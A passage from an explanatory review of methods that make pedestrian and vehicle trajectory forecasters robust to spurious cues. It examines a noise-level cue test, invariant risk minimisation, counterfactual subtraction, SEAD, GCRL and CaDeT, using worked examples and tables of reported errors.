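The quantity $\gamma_t$ is the squared change in velocity over a lag of 8 steps, and $\alpha$ sets the scale of the readings in a scene. The training scenes were HOTEL, UNIV, ZARA1 and ZARA2, with $\alpha$ values of 1, 2, 4 and 8. The test scene was ETH, with $\alpha$ at 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. The last three values are outside the training range.

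In an invented example, a woman walks straight ahead at a constant 0.5 metres per step, or 1.25 metres per second. Her velocity doesn't change, so $\gamma$ is 0 and her reading is $\alpha$. A man walking at the same speed turns back. His movement per step changes from (0.5, 0) to (−0.5, 0), so $\gamma$ is 1 and his reading is $2\alpha$.

| $\alpha$ | Woman walking straight | Man turning back |
|---|---|---|
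| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 8 | 8 | 16 |
| 64 | 64 | 128 |

A reading of 8 comes from the man if $\alpha$ is 4 and from the woman if $\alpha$ is 8. A network that has learned to associate readings near 16 with turning back will misinterpret the woman's reading of 64, even though she moves the same way in every row.

Most changes of direction are much smaller than the man's. At the same speed, a right-angle turn gives a $\gamma$ of 0.5 and a 30-degree turn gives only 0.07. Readings from one scene therefore mostly lie between $\alpha$ and $2\alpha$, and since $\alpha$ doubles from one training scene to the next, the ranges hardly overlap. The reading thus indicates the scene more clearly than the turn. For example, a network could use it to recognise the scene with $\alpha = 8$ and then predict the usual walking pace there. The reading would then be a different kind of false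 cue from the intended one.

Liu and colleagues call $\gamma$ a measure of local curvature, but it also responds to changes in speed. If the woman stopped abruptly without turning, her $\gamma$ would be 0.25. A high $\gamma$ can thus become a cue for slowing down as well as turning.

### Clean positions and a possible leak from the future

The coordinates stay clean throughout, so the test measures whether a forecaster relies on the reading, not whether it can cope with noisy positions. The constant velocity model, for example, has no defence against jitter, but its error would be the same at every $\alpha$ because it doesn't use the reading.

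The design isolates the cue well because the tracks and true futures in ETH are identical at $\alpha = 8$ and $\alpha = 64$. Any increase in error between the two must therefore come from the change in the reading, even though ETH differs from the training scenes in many ways.

The lag of 8 is a more serious problem, because it cannot be calculated from the observed past. The forecaster observes positions 1 to 8, which contain only seven movements, and the first and last are six steps apart. By the printed formula, the reading at step 1 compares the movement from position 1 to 2 with the movement from position 9 to 10, which the forecaster is supposed to predict. The reading at step 8 depends on positions 16 and 17.

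This may be an error in the printed formula. The paper's supplement describes the reading only as a linear function of curvature and gives no lag. The README for the published code, *Robustness of motion forecasting models under spurious shifts*, explains how to run the test but not how to calculate $\gamma$. *Generative Causal Representation Learning for Out-of-Distribution Motion Forecasting* (Shirahmad Gale Bagi, Schulte and colleagues, 2023) repeats the test and prints the same lag of 8.

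If the experiment followed the formula, the forecaster could infer from the noise reading how much each person's velocity was about to change, which no real tracker could reveal. Liu and colleagues' scheme allows a spurious feature to be an effect of the future movement, so this leak wouldn't contradict their theory. But it would make the cue more predictive than a real noise reading, so the test would overstate how much an ordinary forecaster would come to depend on a real one.

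### One output layer for every scene

The proposed remedy is a form of invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. They object to the common practice of pooling and shuffling data from different sources, because this destroys the information about which correlations are stable. Their example is a classifier that learns to recognise cows by green pasture. Suppose 80 percent of the cows in one set of photographs stand on grass and 90 percent in another. That difference, which is lost when the sets are merged, is a sign that grass is an unreliable feature.

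A small invented forecaster shows how a training method can use such differences. Suppose that everyone who turns ends up 1 metre to the side, and that the noise reading for a turning person is 2 in scene A and 4 in scene B. The forecaster predicts the sideways shift by multiplying the reading by a weight $w$. Its squared errors for turning people are

$$R^A(w) = (2w - 1)^2, \qquad R^B(w) = (4w - 1)^2 .$$

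The best weight is 0.5 in scene A and 0.25 in scene B. With equal numbers of people from each scene, ERM minimises the sum of the two errors, which gives $w = 0.3$. Training stops there because the slopes of the two errors, −1.6 in scene A and +1.6 in scene B, cancel, even though a larger weight would reduce the error in scene A and a smaller one would reduce it in scene B. In a third scene where a turning person's reading is 32, the forecaster predicts a shift of 9.6 metres.

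An invariance penalty prevents the cancellation by squaring each slope before adding them, which gives 2.56 + 2.56 = 5.12. No single weight brings both slopes to zero, because the slope is zero at a weight of 0.5 in scene A and 0.25 in scene B. The network can avoid the penalty only by using another feature of its input, such as the start of a turn in the observed steps, for which both slopes are zero at the same weight.

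In a real forecaster, an encoder $\phi$ turns the observed past into features and an output module $g$ turns the features into a path. If $R^e$ is the average error in scene $e$ and $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of training scenes, the principle is

$$\min_{\phi,\,g}\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}} R^e(\phi, g) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g \in \arg\min_{g^*} R^e(\phi, g^*) \;\text{ for every } e .$$

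The condition requires that, given the features, a single output module be the best possible in every scene. Training with this condition is impractical because checking it means finding each scene's best output module again after every change to the encoder.

Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the condition with a penalty. The obvious choice, the distance between the shared output layer and the best one for each scene, works badly because the encoder can reduce it by enlarging the false cue. If the encoder shrinks the cue to a hundredth of its size, the best output weight for that cue becomes a hundred times as large, so the distance grows as the encoder comes closer to ignoring the cue. It drops to zero only when the cue has disappeared completely.

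The slope of the error has neither fault. It is zero when the output layer is optimal for a scene (at least for the simple output layers and error measures in the derivation), and it shrinks smoothly as the encoder drops the cue. One loophole remains, since a network can shrink its features and enlarge its output weights to match, which lowers the slope without changing a single prediction. Arjovsky and colleagues closed it by fixing the output layer at the number 1 and training only the rest of the network. Liu and colleagues print a version that trains both parts:

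$$\min_{\phi,\,g}\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}} \Big[\, R^e(\phi, g) + \lambda\, \big\lVert \nabla_g R^e(\phi, g) \big\rVert^2 \,\Big].$$

Here $\nabla_g R^e$ is the gradient of the error in scene $e$ with respect to the output module, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. As written, this version may only partly close the loophole.

Some simpler remedies would not remove the false cue. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, under fairly general conditions, training for the lowest error in the worst scene amounts to weighting some scenes more than others. In the example with scenes A and B, every such weighting gives a $w$ between 0.25 and 0.5, so the forecaster keeps using the reading. Making the features of different scenes similar, as T-GNN does, can remove real differences such as crowding. The invariance penalty lets features differ between scenes as long as the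 same features lead to the same movement everywhere.

The penalty does not separate spurious features from motion styles, however, because the relation of both to the future path changes between scenes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this drawback, and the penalty alone gave no clear advantage in their simulated tests of motion style. They add a separate encoder for styles. Pourkeshavarz, Zhang and Rasouli (2024), in *CaDeT*, also separate invariant from variable features in a forecaster for vehicles. They blame overfitting to spurious correlations for much of such forecasters' sensitivity to small disturbances.

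### Forecasts that shrink as the reading grows

Liu and colleagues ran the noise-cue test with STGAT, a forecaster that uses LSTMs for each person's motion and a graph network for the neighbours. They trained it separately with ERM, with the invariance penalty, and with a counterfactual method that tries to estimate the bias in the data and subtract it. Each result is an average over five training runs.

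All three did well when $\alpha$ was between 1 and 8. At $\alpha = 64$, the ERM model's ADE rose to about 3.0 metres, three times its error within the training range, and the counterfactual model's rose to about 2.5 metres. The invariant models' error rose much less, and those with a larger $\lambda$ were steadier.

In one plotted example, the ERM and counterfactual models predicted shorter and shorter paths as $\alpha$ increased, as if the person were suddenly slowing down. At $\alpha = 64$, the ERM model's average error was 3.0 metres. A forecaster that predicted no movement at all would have the same average error for someone who walked straight on at 0.46 metres per step, the average in the ETH recordings, because its error would grow from 0.46 metres at the first step to 5.5 metres at the twelfth. This suggests that the ERM model shortened paths widely, probably because it had learned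 to treat very high readings as a sign that people were about to stop.

Shirahmad Gale Bagi and colleagues repeated the test with the published code and added their own method, GCRL. The table shows the ADE on ETH in metres.

| Training method | $\alpha = 8$ | $\alpha = 16$ | $\alpha = 32$ | $\alpha = 64$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.80 | 2.15 | 2.64 | 2.68 |
| Counterfactual | 0.80 | 1.62 | 2.32 | 2.68 |
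| Invariance penalty, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.94 | 1.04 | 1.52 | 1.96 |
| Invariance penalty, $\lambda = 3$ | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.18 | 1.27 |
| Invariance penalty, $\lambda = 5$ | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.56 |
| GCRL | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The table supports the main finding. The ERM model's error more than doubles as soon as the readings leave the training range, while the invariant models' error changes little at $\alpha = 16$. But at $\alpha = 64$ the counterfactual method loses its advantage over ERM, and the error is higher with $\lambda = 5$ than with $\lambda = 3$, so a stronger penalty doesn't always help. The table gives no spread over training runs, so the difference between the two penalties could be due to chance.

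All of the invariant models still depend on the reading to some extent. Between $\alpha = 8$ and $\alpha = 64$, the error rises by 40 percent for $\lambda = 3$ and 59 percent for $\lambda = 5$, and it more than doubles for $\lambda = 1$. The penalty also raises the error within the training range, to between 0.91 and 0.98, compared with 0.80 for ERM. Part of that difference may arise because using the cue lowers the error as long as its scale is familiar from training. If the readings did contain information about the future, removing the dependence on them would raise the error more than removing the dependence on a real noise reading.

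GCRL learns one set of hidden features that should be common to all scenes and another for motion style, and uses both to predict the future and reconstruct the observed past. Shirahmad Gale Bagi and colleagues say its error stays constant because it removes the noise as it reconstructs clean inputs. But the test never adds noise to the coordinates. The error stays at 0.97 while the noise-level reading grows eightfold, more likely because the forecast doesn't depend on that reading.

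Deleting the third input would have the same effect. Neither group reports the error of STGAT trained without that input, which is the natural baseline for this test. If that error were about 0.8, the more elaborate methods would be less accurate than STGAT trained without the input. For comparison, Schöller and colleagues measured an ADE of 0.58 on ETH for the constant velocity model, though their selection of tracks makes the task somewhat easier.

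An engineer who suspects that a particular input is a false cue can drop it without needing an invariance penalty. The penalty would be most useful against false cues that nobody has identified, but the test with an added reading can't show whether the penalty works against those.

### HOTEL without the added reading

A test on the original recordings is closer to that situation. Liu and colleagues trained STGAT on ETH, UNIV, ZARA1 and ZARA2 without a noise reading and tested it on HOTEL, with one prediction per person. The README for their code lists averages over five training runs.

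| Training method | ADE on HOTEL | FDE on HOTEL |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.536 ± 0.015 | 1.088 ± 0.039 |
| Counterfactual | 0.512 ± 0.057 | 1.029 ± 0.136 |
| Invariance penalty | 0.457 ± 0.054 | 0.918 ± 0.098 |

The penalty lowers the ADE by 15 percent compared with ERM. If the figures after the ± signs are standard deviations, this difference of 0.079 metres is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance variation between training runs. The 0.055-metre difference from the counterfactual method is only about one and a half times its standard error and could well be chance. Repeated runs also don't show how much the benefit would vary between places, and HOTEL is the only unmodified scene for which the researchers report results.

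It isn't clear what the penalty corrected. The best-documented problem with HOTEL is that its paths run at right angles to those in the other four scenes. An invariance penalty can only detect correlations that differ among the training scenes, so it is unlikely to stop a model from predicting movement along the usual axis, which works in all four.

The gain might instead come from weighting the scenes equally. The penalized objective averages the error within each scene first, so ETH counts as much as UNIV, whereas ERM weights every example equally and UNIV dominates. Training a third model with equal scene weights but $\lambda = 0$ would separate the effect of the weighting from that of the penalty.

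All three models did much worse than the constant velocity model, for which Schöller and colleagues report an ADE of 0.27 and an FDE of 0.51 on HOTEL. The figures are not directly comparable, because they also tested on tracks with as few as two future steps. Other studies also differ in the track lengths they use. *TrajFlow* trains only on tracks with all 20 positions but accepts 10 when testing. Liu and colleagues describe the usual task of predicting twelve steps and mention no shorter tracks.

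The difference in preparation probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Uhlemann and colleagues measured an average ADE for the constant velocity model that was a third higher than the one Schöller and colleagues measured. If the error on HOTEL rose by the same proportion, it would be about 0.36, still well below 0.457. So a forecaster can have significantly less error than its ERM version in a new scene and still be less accurate there than the constant velocity model.

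Random rotation also seems to work better on this scene, since it cut ADE by a third for the small network that Schöller and colleagues tested. But somebody had to notice the problem with direction before applying it, while the penalty required only labels for the recording locations.

### Too few scenes, and the wrong division into scenes

Theorists have criticised invariant risk minimisation in general, and several of their objections apply to pedestrians with particular force.

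The number of training scenes is the most obvious weakness. Each scene rules out some false correlations, and a network with many inputs has many to rule out. For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues proved that invariance across the training environments carries over to new ones if there are at least

$$d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

sufficiently different environments, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $r$ is the number of independent features that the model keeps. In the noise-cue test, a person's past consists of eight positions with two coordinates and one reading each, so $d$ is 24. A model that kept the 16 coordinates and discarded the eight readings would have $r = 16$, and the formula gives 24 − 16 + 1.5 = 9.5, or ten scenes. The leave-one-out test on ETH-UCY provides four, and two of them show the same street unless one of the ZARA recordings is the test set.

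Arjovsky and colleagues reply that their theorem is pessimistic and that two environments were often enough in their experiments. In one experiment, a model classified handwritten digits coloured so that colour predicted the label better than shape did. The link between colour and label was stronger in one training set than in the other, and this difference was the only evidence that colour was unreliable. The noise-cue results also support the reply, since four scenes were enough to make the forecaster much less sensitive to the reading. However, each experiment has a single strong false cue that varies in a simple way. Real scenes differ in speed, crowding, layout and direction at once, so four scenes leave many possible explanations for the differences.

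Arjovsky and colleagues also could not extend their theorem to nonlinear models such as neural networks, and even in the linear case the result of training can depend on the network's starting weights. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) presents a simple case in which the method selects an invariant model that does worse in new environments than another invariant model. *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) addresses the lack of guarantees by studying when the method achieves the lowest worst-case error over all environments, including unseen ones.

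*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* points out that a rule that is invariant given unlimited data may not look invariant in a limited sample. The ETH scene has only 181 tracks by Xu and colleagues' count, and many of them overlap. A few unusual walkers could make the best output layer for ETH differ by chance from those for the other scenes, and the penalty would then push the network away from a relation that holds everywhere. Training in small batches makes this worse, because squaring a noisy slope counts the noise as disagreement between scenes. Arjovsky and colleagues avoid this bias by multiplying the slopes from two separate batches, but this can't make up for a scene with too few people.

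The penalty can also fail to exclude a false cue if the cue reveals which scene an example comes from. *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) reports experiments on digits whose colour was closely tied to both the label and the training set. As these links became stronger, both ERM and invariant risk minimisation were more likely to learn the colour.

The noise reading has the same property. Because the readings from the four training scenes hardly overlap, a network can infer $\alpha$ from the size of a reading and then calculate $\gamma = \sigma/\alpha - 1$. Since $\gamma$ means the same thing in all four scenes, the penalty doesn't discourage the network from using it. But the network has learned the conversion only for readings up to about 16, and it may give a meaningless result for a reading of 64. This could be why the invariant models still get worse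 at $\alpha = 64$. The shortcut would be harder to learn if the ranges overlapped, for example with $\alpha$ between 1 and 1.5 in training.

Another objection is that ordinary training (ERM) is often just as good. DomainBed, a benchmark built by two of the inventors of invariant risk minimisation, compares methods for coping with new environments under equal conditions. *RiskTraf* (2026), a study of road-traffic forecasting, summarises the results as showing that these methods improve little on ERM when the division into environments doesn't match the false correlation. Dividing pedestrian data by recording location may be a poor choice. ZARA1 and ZARA2 have the same layout, so comparing them cannot reveal a model's reliance on that layout, although they differ in speed and crowding.

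*RiskTraf* uses traffic conditions as environments, defined by past speed and how much of the time vehicles occupy the road, and penalises differences in error between them during training. A pedestrian version could group the recordings by crowding and walking speed. That would provide more environments than there are places, but Arjovsky and colleagues warn that splitting data by an arbitrary variable can create new spurious correlations and destroy the stable relation that the method is supposed to find. Splitting at random doesn't help either, because all the parts then have the same distribution.

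Variance risk extrapolation penalises the variance of the error $R^e$ across the training scenes. Errors in metres are larger where people walk faster, so even a forecaster that had learned only true laws of movement would have unequal errors in ETH and HOTEL. A strong penalty could reduce the inequality by making the forecasts for slow walkers worse. The README for the noise-cue test lists this method as a later addition, but its table of results doesn't include it.

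Finally, the researcher has to choose $\lambda$. Liu and colleagues searched values from 0.001 to 100, but their supplement doesn't state which data they used to choose between them. If they used the test scene, their results are too favourable, because labelled data from a new place isn't available before a robot starts working there. Arjovsky and colleagues chose $\lambda$ using one of their three training environments in an experiment with simulated data. A researcher who sets aside one ETH-UCY scene to do this has only three left for training, and the best $\lambda$ for that scene may not be the best for the next one. Even within the ETH scene, the best of the three values in the repeated noise-cue test was 5 at $\alpha = 32$ and 3 at $\alpha = 64$.

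## Causal corrections for scene and crowd bias

An invariance penalty finds unreliable cues by comparing training scenes, so it works only if the scenes differ in ways that expose those cues. Other methods start from an assumption about cause and effect and use it to correct the forecast. They borrow from causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effect of changing one variable and leaving the rest alone.

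### A pedestrian who has just slowed down

*Causal Reasoning Meets Visual Representation Learning* (2022) defines a confounder as a variable that affects both the input and the outcome and so creates a spurious correlation between them. Crowding is an example. People in a crowd often slow down and often step aside for others, so the two behaviors are correlated even if slowing has little effect on stepping aside.

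In an invented example, half the people in the training data cross a crowded square and half walk along a quiet street. In the square, 80 percent of people have just slowed down, compared with 20 percent in the street. The table gives the share of people who then step aside.

| | Has just slowed down | Has not slowed down |
|---|---|---|
| Crowded square | 60% | 50% |
| Quiet street | 20% | 10% |

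Slowing raises the chance of stepping aside by 10 percentage points in either place, but a forecaster given only a person's own track cannot distinguish the two places. Four in five of the people who have slowed down are in the square, so the forecaster learns to predict a 52 percent chance of stepping aside for them (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 20) and an 18 percent chance for everybody else. Slowing accounts for 10 points of that 34-point gap, and the crowd accounts for the other 24.

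Researchers could remove the crowd's contribution by intervening. If they picked people at random in both places and made them slow down, half of the slowed people would be in each place. Backdoor adjustment estimates the result of such an experiment from ordinary recordings:

$$P(Y \mid do(X=x)) = \sum_s P(Y \mid X=x, S=s)\,P(S=s).$$

Here $X$ is the observed history, $Y$ is the future, $S$ is the setting, and $do(X=x)$ means setting the history to $x$ by intervention. Ordinary prediction weights each setting by $P(S=s \mid X=x)$, its share among people with that history. The adjustment uses the setting's overall share instead. It gives 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 20 = 40 percent for people who slow down and 30 percent for the rest, and the difference matches the true 10-point effect.

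The formula works only if $S$ is recorded and accounts for all the confounding. Pedestrian datasets have no label for the social setting, and four methods work around the missing label in different ways.

| Method | Assumed source of false links | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual analysis | Surroundings that differ between training and use | Subtracts a second prediction, made with a neutral history |
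| Social environment adjustment (SEAD) | A hidden social setting | Mixes in 32 learned "settings" |
| Generative causal representation learning (GCRL) | Hidden laws and local styles | Infers both from the history and predicts with them |
| CaDeT | Irrelevant patterns in traffic | Splits the features in two and disturbs one part during training |

### Subtracting a forecast made with a neutral history

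Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Human Trajectory Prediction via Counterfactual Analysis*, worry that a network will rely too heavily on its surroundings. If most people at the crossroads in the training data turn left, for example, it may predict left turns at every crossroads. Their method runs the same network twice and outputs the difference:

$$\hat{Y}_{\text{causal}} = F(X, E) - F(x', E).$$

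$E$ is the surroundings and $x'$ is a neutral history, in which zeros, the average over all tracks, or random numbers replace the network's features for the person's past. The second prediction depends only on the surroundings, so Chen and colleagues treat it as the bias. Training minimises the squared distance between the true future and the difference between the two predictions.

They added the method to STGAT and Social-STGCNN. Neither network takes scene images, so $E$ contains only the neighbours. With zeros as the neutral history, Social-STGCNN's best-of-20 ADE over the five ETH-UCY scenes fell from 0.45 to 0.43 metres, and its FDE fell from 0.75 to 0.66 metres. When they added scene images, the corrected version's ADE was again 0.43 and its FDE was 0.73, so the images did not help.

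The gains for STGAT were larger, but they depended on who ran the network. In *Causal Intervention for Human Trajectory Prediction with Cross Attention Mechanism*, Ge, Song and Huang (2023) repeated the experiment with the published code.

| Model | Who reported the result | ADE | FDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| STGAT | Its inventors | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| STGAT | Chen and colleagues | 0.47 | 0.93 |
| STGAT | Ge and colleagues | 0.47 | 0.99 |
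| STGAT with subtraction | Chen and colleagues | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| STGAT with subtraction | Ge and colleagues | 0.43 | 0.86 |

The subtraction lowered the error in both reruns, by 0.07 and 0.04 metres. However, the corrected network in the second rerun was no more accurate than the uncorrected network in the paper that introduced it, so differences between software set-ups change the error about as much as the subtraction does.

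### What the subtraction removes

Neighbours and walls are real causes of movement, but subtracting one prediction from the other can remove their effects. If a group standing on the pavement shifted everyone's path 0.4 metres to the left, whatever their speed, both predictions would contain that shift and the subtraction would cancel it. In the crowd example, the subtraction gives 60 − 50 = 10 percent for somebody who has slowed down in the square. This is the effect of slowing, but a car needs the total chance of stepping aside, which is 60 percent.

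This objection would be decisive if researchers trained the network normally and subtracted its forecast for the neutral history afterwards. But Chen and colleagues train it on the difference between the two forecasts, so the network can include the 0.4-metre shift when it receives a real history and leave it out when it receives the neutral one. The shift then survives the subtraction. The difference can equal any forecast that is zero for the neutral history.

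For the same reason, the subtraction is not guaranteed to remove false effects. If predicting left turns at crossroads lowers the training error, the network can include them in the first prediction and leave them out of the second. The only firm constraint is that the output must be zero for the neutral history, whatever the surroundings. This constraint may be weak, because a feature vector of zeros may not match any real track. It could still reduce overfitting, which might explain the gains, but lower error on ETH-UCY does not show that the network has stopped relying on false cues.

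Qian, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran a harder test in *AdapTraj*, using ETH-UCY, the Stanford Drone Dataset and two other datasets, and training on three and testing on the fourth. Subtraction raised the average ADE from 0.69 to 1.14 metres for the forecaster PECNet and from 0.69 to 1.24 metres for the forecaster LBEBM. They attribute the increase to the loss of real information about neighbours.

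Qian and colleagues' PECNet result has another possible explanation. On three of the four test sets, the ADE rose by 28 to 49 percent while the FDE hardly changed or fell. PECNet predicts an endpoint first and then fills in the path, so the subtraction may have harmed only the second step, perhaps because of how they attached it. LBEBM's errors rose on both measures on every test set, which is stronger evidence against the method. However, Qian and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and Chen and colleagues had improved PECNet's ADE by about 10 percent when they trained and tested it within the Stanford Drone Dataset. The subtraction is meant to help forecasters handle a change of place, but it may help on familiar data and fail when the place really changes.

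### Thirty-two learned social settings

Ge and colleagues treat the social setting as the confounder and try to compute the adjustment itself. They note that people in the crowded UNIV scene often walk in groups, while those in HOTEL mostly walk apart. Two strangers may walk side by side at the same speed only because the crowd forces them to, and a network could wrongly treat them as a group.

Since nobody has labelled the settings, their method, SEAD, learns $n = 32$ vectors $s_i$ to represent typical ones and gives each a probability of $1/n$. An attention module compares the person's features $x$ with each vector and computes a weighted mixture:

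$$z = W_o \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{softmax}_i\!\left(\frac{q^\top k_i}{\sqrt{d}}\right) v_i\,\frac{1}{n}, \qquad q = W_q x,\quad k_i = W_k s_i,\quad v_i = W_v s_i .$$

The product $q^\top k_i$ scores how well the person's features match setting $i$, and $d$ is the dimension of the vectors. The softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The decoder then predicts from $x + z$.

These weights depend on the person's history, and the adjustment is meant to remove that dependence. If someone has slowed down, the crowded square could get a weight of 80 percent, as in ordinary prediction, when the formula requires 50 percent. The factor $1/n$ doesn't prevent this, because it scales every term equally and the network can compensate by enlarging $W_o$. Training also doesn't tie the vectors to social settings, so they may represent any pattern that lowers the error.

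SEAD improved all four forecasters that Ge and colleagues tried. It lowered ADE from 0.47 to 0.42 for STGAT, from 0.45 to 0.42 for Social-STGCNN, from 0.56 to 0.52 for a transformer network, and from 0.43 to 0.40 for STGAT with Chen and colleagues' subtraction. About 60 percent of plain STGAT's gain came from the ETH scene, where ADE fell from 0.83 to 0.68, but the original STGAT paper had reported 0.65 there without any correction.

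Ge and colleagues tested whether extra attention alone explains the gain by replacing their module with ordinary self-attention, which has no learned settings. STGAT's ADE stayed at 0.47, and they conclude that the causal intervention accounts for the gain. The result supports only the narrower conclusion that the learned vectors help. A better control would keep the vectors but make their weights independent of the history, as the formula requires.

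The size of the gain is also uncertain. STGAT's ADE was 0.42 with 32 vectors, 0.46 with 16 and 0.45 with 64. Ge and colleagues compared these settings on the same five test scenes used for the final scores, so 0.42 probably understates the method's error.

### Shared laws, local styles and the claim of noise removal

GCRL, the method that Shirahmad Gale Bagi and colleagues tested on the noise-level cue, assumes two hidden confounders. $Z$ stands for influences common to all scenes, such as physical laws, and $S$ for influences that vary by scene, such as motion style. In scene $e$, the adjusted forecast is

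$$p(Y \mid do(X), e) = \iint p(Y \mid X, S, Z)\,p(S \mid e)\,p(Z)\,dS\,dZ .$$

An encoder infers both variables, $Z$ and $S$, from the observed track, and the rest of the network uses them to reconstruct that track and predict the future one. Training pulls the values of $Z$ towards a single distribution for all scenes. The values of $S$ may form clusters, ideally one for each scene.

The formula requires $S$ and $Z$ to be drawn from their overall distributions. But when forecasting, GCRL draws them from distributions that the encoder infers from the person's own track, and Shirahmad Gale Bagi and colleagues treat the result as the effect of an intervention. As in SEAD, the history influences weights that were supposed to be independent of it.

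GCRL's error on the noise-level cue stayed at 0.97 metres, but the positions in that test were clean, so the result cannot support the GCRL paper's claim that the method removes noise. The training objective also gives little reason to expect noise removal, because the network is trained to reproduce the track it receives, noise included. A network that compresses its input might still smooth out some jitter. To show this, researchers would have to add jitter to the positions and compare the reconstruction with the clean track.

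Another of their experiments casts doubt on what $Z$ represents. They trained GCRL five times on simulated crowds and measured how well the hidden variables agreed between runs, after allowing for differences in scale and orientation. The correlation was 0.956 for $S$ but only 0.049 for $Z$, although $Z$ is supposed to capture universal laws. They suggest that tracks alone contain too little information, since learning how people avoid obstacles would require pictures of the obstacles. Yet forecasts from $Z$ alone had half the error of forecasts from $S$ alone, so each run evidently learned something useful in $Z$, even though what it learned differed between runs.

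### Disturbing the spurious half in traffic scenes

CaDeT, by Pourkeshavarz and colleagues, uses attention to split the features of a traffic scene. For two road users whose features give the vectors $q$ and $k$, it computes two sets of weights:

$$\alpha_C = \mathrm{softmax}\big(q k^\top/\sqrt{d}\big), \qquad \alpha_S = \mathrm{softmax}\big({-q k^\top}/\sqrt{d}\big).$$

A road user with a high weight in the "causal" set $\alpha_C$ has a low weight in the "spurious" set $\alpha_S$. During training, the method estimates how much the mean and spread of the features vary within a batch of examples, and uses these estimates to create many altered versions of the spurious features. It penalizes variance in the prediction error across these versions. After training, the forecaster predicts from the causal features alone.

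The network has no labels showing which road users are causal. It learns to give high causal weights to whatever helps prediction in the training data, so a false cue that works throughout those data can end up among the causal features, to which the disturbances are not applied. Jost and colleagues also cite research showing that attention weights often differ from other measures of a feature's importance.

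The perturbation tests are still encouraging. When Pourkeshavarz and colleagues deleted the road users labelled non-causal in the Waymo data, CaDeT's error changed by an average of 0.026 metres per scene, compared with 0.067 for SceneTransformer. The two models were about equally accurate on the original scenes, with errors of 0.253 metres for CaDeT and 0.250 for SceneTransformer. They report no matching test with the causal road users deleted, so CaDeT may rely less on all neighbouring road users, including the causal ones.

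They also altered the observed motion of road users in Argoverse 2, searching for small changes that raise the error. CaDeT's average error rose from 0.701 to 0.841 metres, or 20 percent, and Forecast-MAE's rose from 0.712 to 0.879 metres, or 23 percent. When both models had trained on half the data, CaDeT's error rose by 21 percent and Forecast-MAE's by 55 percent.

The accompanying robustness scores are less trustworthy. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues base them on the average absolute change in error per scene, which they report as 0.087 metres for CaDeT with the full data. But the average error rose by 0.140 metres, and the average absolute change cannot be smaller than the change in the average. Eight of the twelve entries in that comparison have the same inconsistency.

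CaDeT trained on Miami, Pittsburgh and Austin had an error of 0.638 metres in other cities, lower than its 0.713 metres after training on all the cities. Forecast-MAE's error was higher in unfamiliar cities, as expected, at 0.897 metres compared with 0.837 metres after training on all the cities. The test scenes differ between the two conditions, so CaDeT's lower error doesn't mean that unfamiliarity helps. Comparing the two models in the same unfamiliar cities is more useful, and there CaDeT's error was 0.259 metres lower.

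### Newer methods and unmeasured confounders

Later methods still have to estimate the confounder. *C²INet* (2024) infers it from the observed track. *CausalVAD* (2026), a driving method, calls the confounder "latent and high-dimensional" and substitutes a learned proxy. The adjustment formula is valid for the real confounder, but many proxies can fit the same training data, and low prediction error doesn't show which of them would remove the spurious correlation.

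*Beyond Patterns* (Wang, Liao et al., 2025) combines backdoor adjustment with subtraction for road traffic. It treats the road map as a confounder, generates several variants of the map's features, and averages the forecasts over them with equal weights. It then subtracts the average forecast computed the same way for a neutral history. The averaging is hard to justify because the map is known, and a car approaching a junction will follow that junction's lanes, not an average of possible ones. If the variants stay close to the real map, the averaging may simply make the network less sensitive to small map errors.

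On nuScenes, removing all the causal components raised the best-of-five ADE from 1.17 to 1.59 metres. But Wang and colleagues also used a simpler decoder in that comparison, so the increase doesn't measure the value of the causal components alone. They describe the noise-level cue as simulating observation noise, although their formula defines only the familiar extra reading.

*A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2026) illustrates its method with eight unfamiliar nuScenes scenes, including one in which two competing models predict paths that hit pedestrians. It attributes its smoother turns to built-in limits on how a vehicle can move. These limits hold in every city and can be applied without identifying a confounder.

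### Should a forecaster predict the effect of an intervention?

Even a perfect adjustment might be the wrong goal. A forecaster observes a person slowing down but does not cause it, so her slowing is evidence that she is in a crowd, and the adjustment discards that evidence. In a town with the same mix of places as the training data, 52 percent of people who slow down step aside, so the adjusted forecast of 40 percent is too low. A forecaster that can count the neighbours should predict 60 percent in the square and 20 percent in the street, and it needs no adjustment.

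Intervention is meant to improve forecasts in new places. In a new town where half the people are again in a crowd, people in the quiet street might slow down just as often as those in the crowd, to look in shop windows. Slowing would then no longer indicate crowding, and the adjusted 40 percent would be exactly right. This holds only if the new town has the same share of crowded places as the training data. In a town that is crowded everywhere, the correct figure is 60 percent, and the unadjusted 52 percent is closer. In one that is quiet everywhere, it is 20 percent, and the adjusted forecast is closer. Backdoor adjustment therefore protects against changes in how strongly the history indicates the setting, but not against changes in how common each setting is.

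Evidence from other fields favours using all available information. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, compared predictors on 16 tasks in areas such as health, employment and education. On every task, predictors that used all features were more accurate than those restricted to causal features, in both the original and new domains. Restricting predictors to causal features also did not reduce the loss of accuracy between domains. Methods designed for causal generalisation did no better than ordinary training on the causal features.

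*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) disputes how much this proves. In those tasks, some non-causal features were stable across domains, while the relation between some causal features and the outcome changed. On this view, the experiments show that the assumptions behind causal generalisation failed in those data, but not whether causal predictors would do better where they hold.

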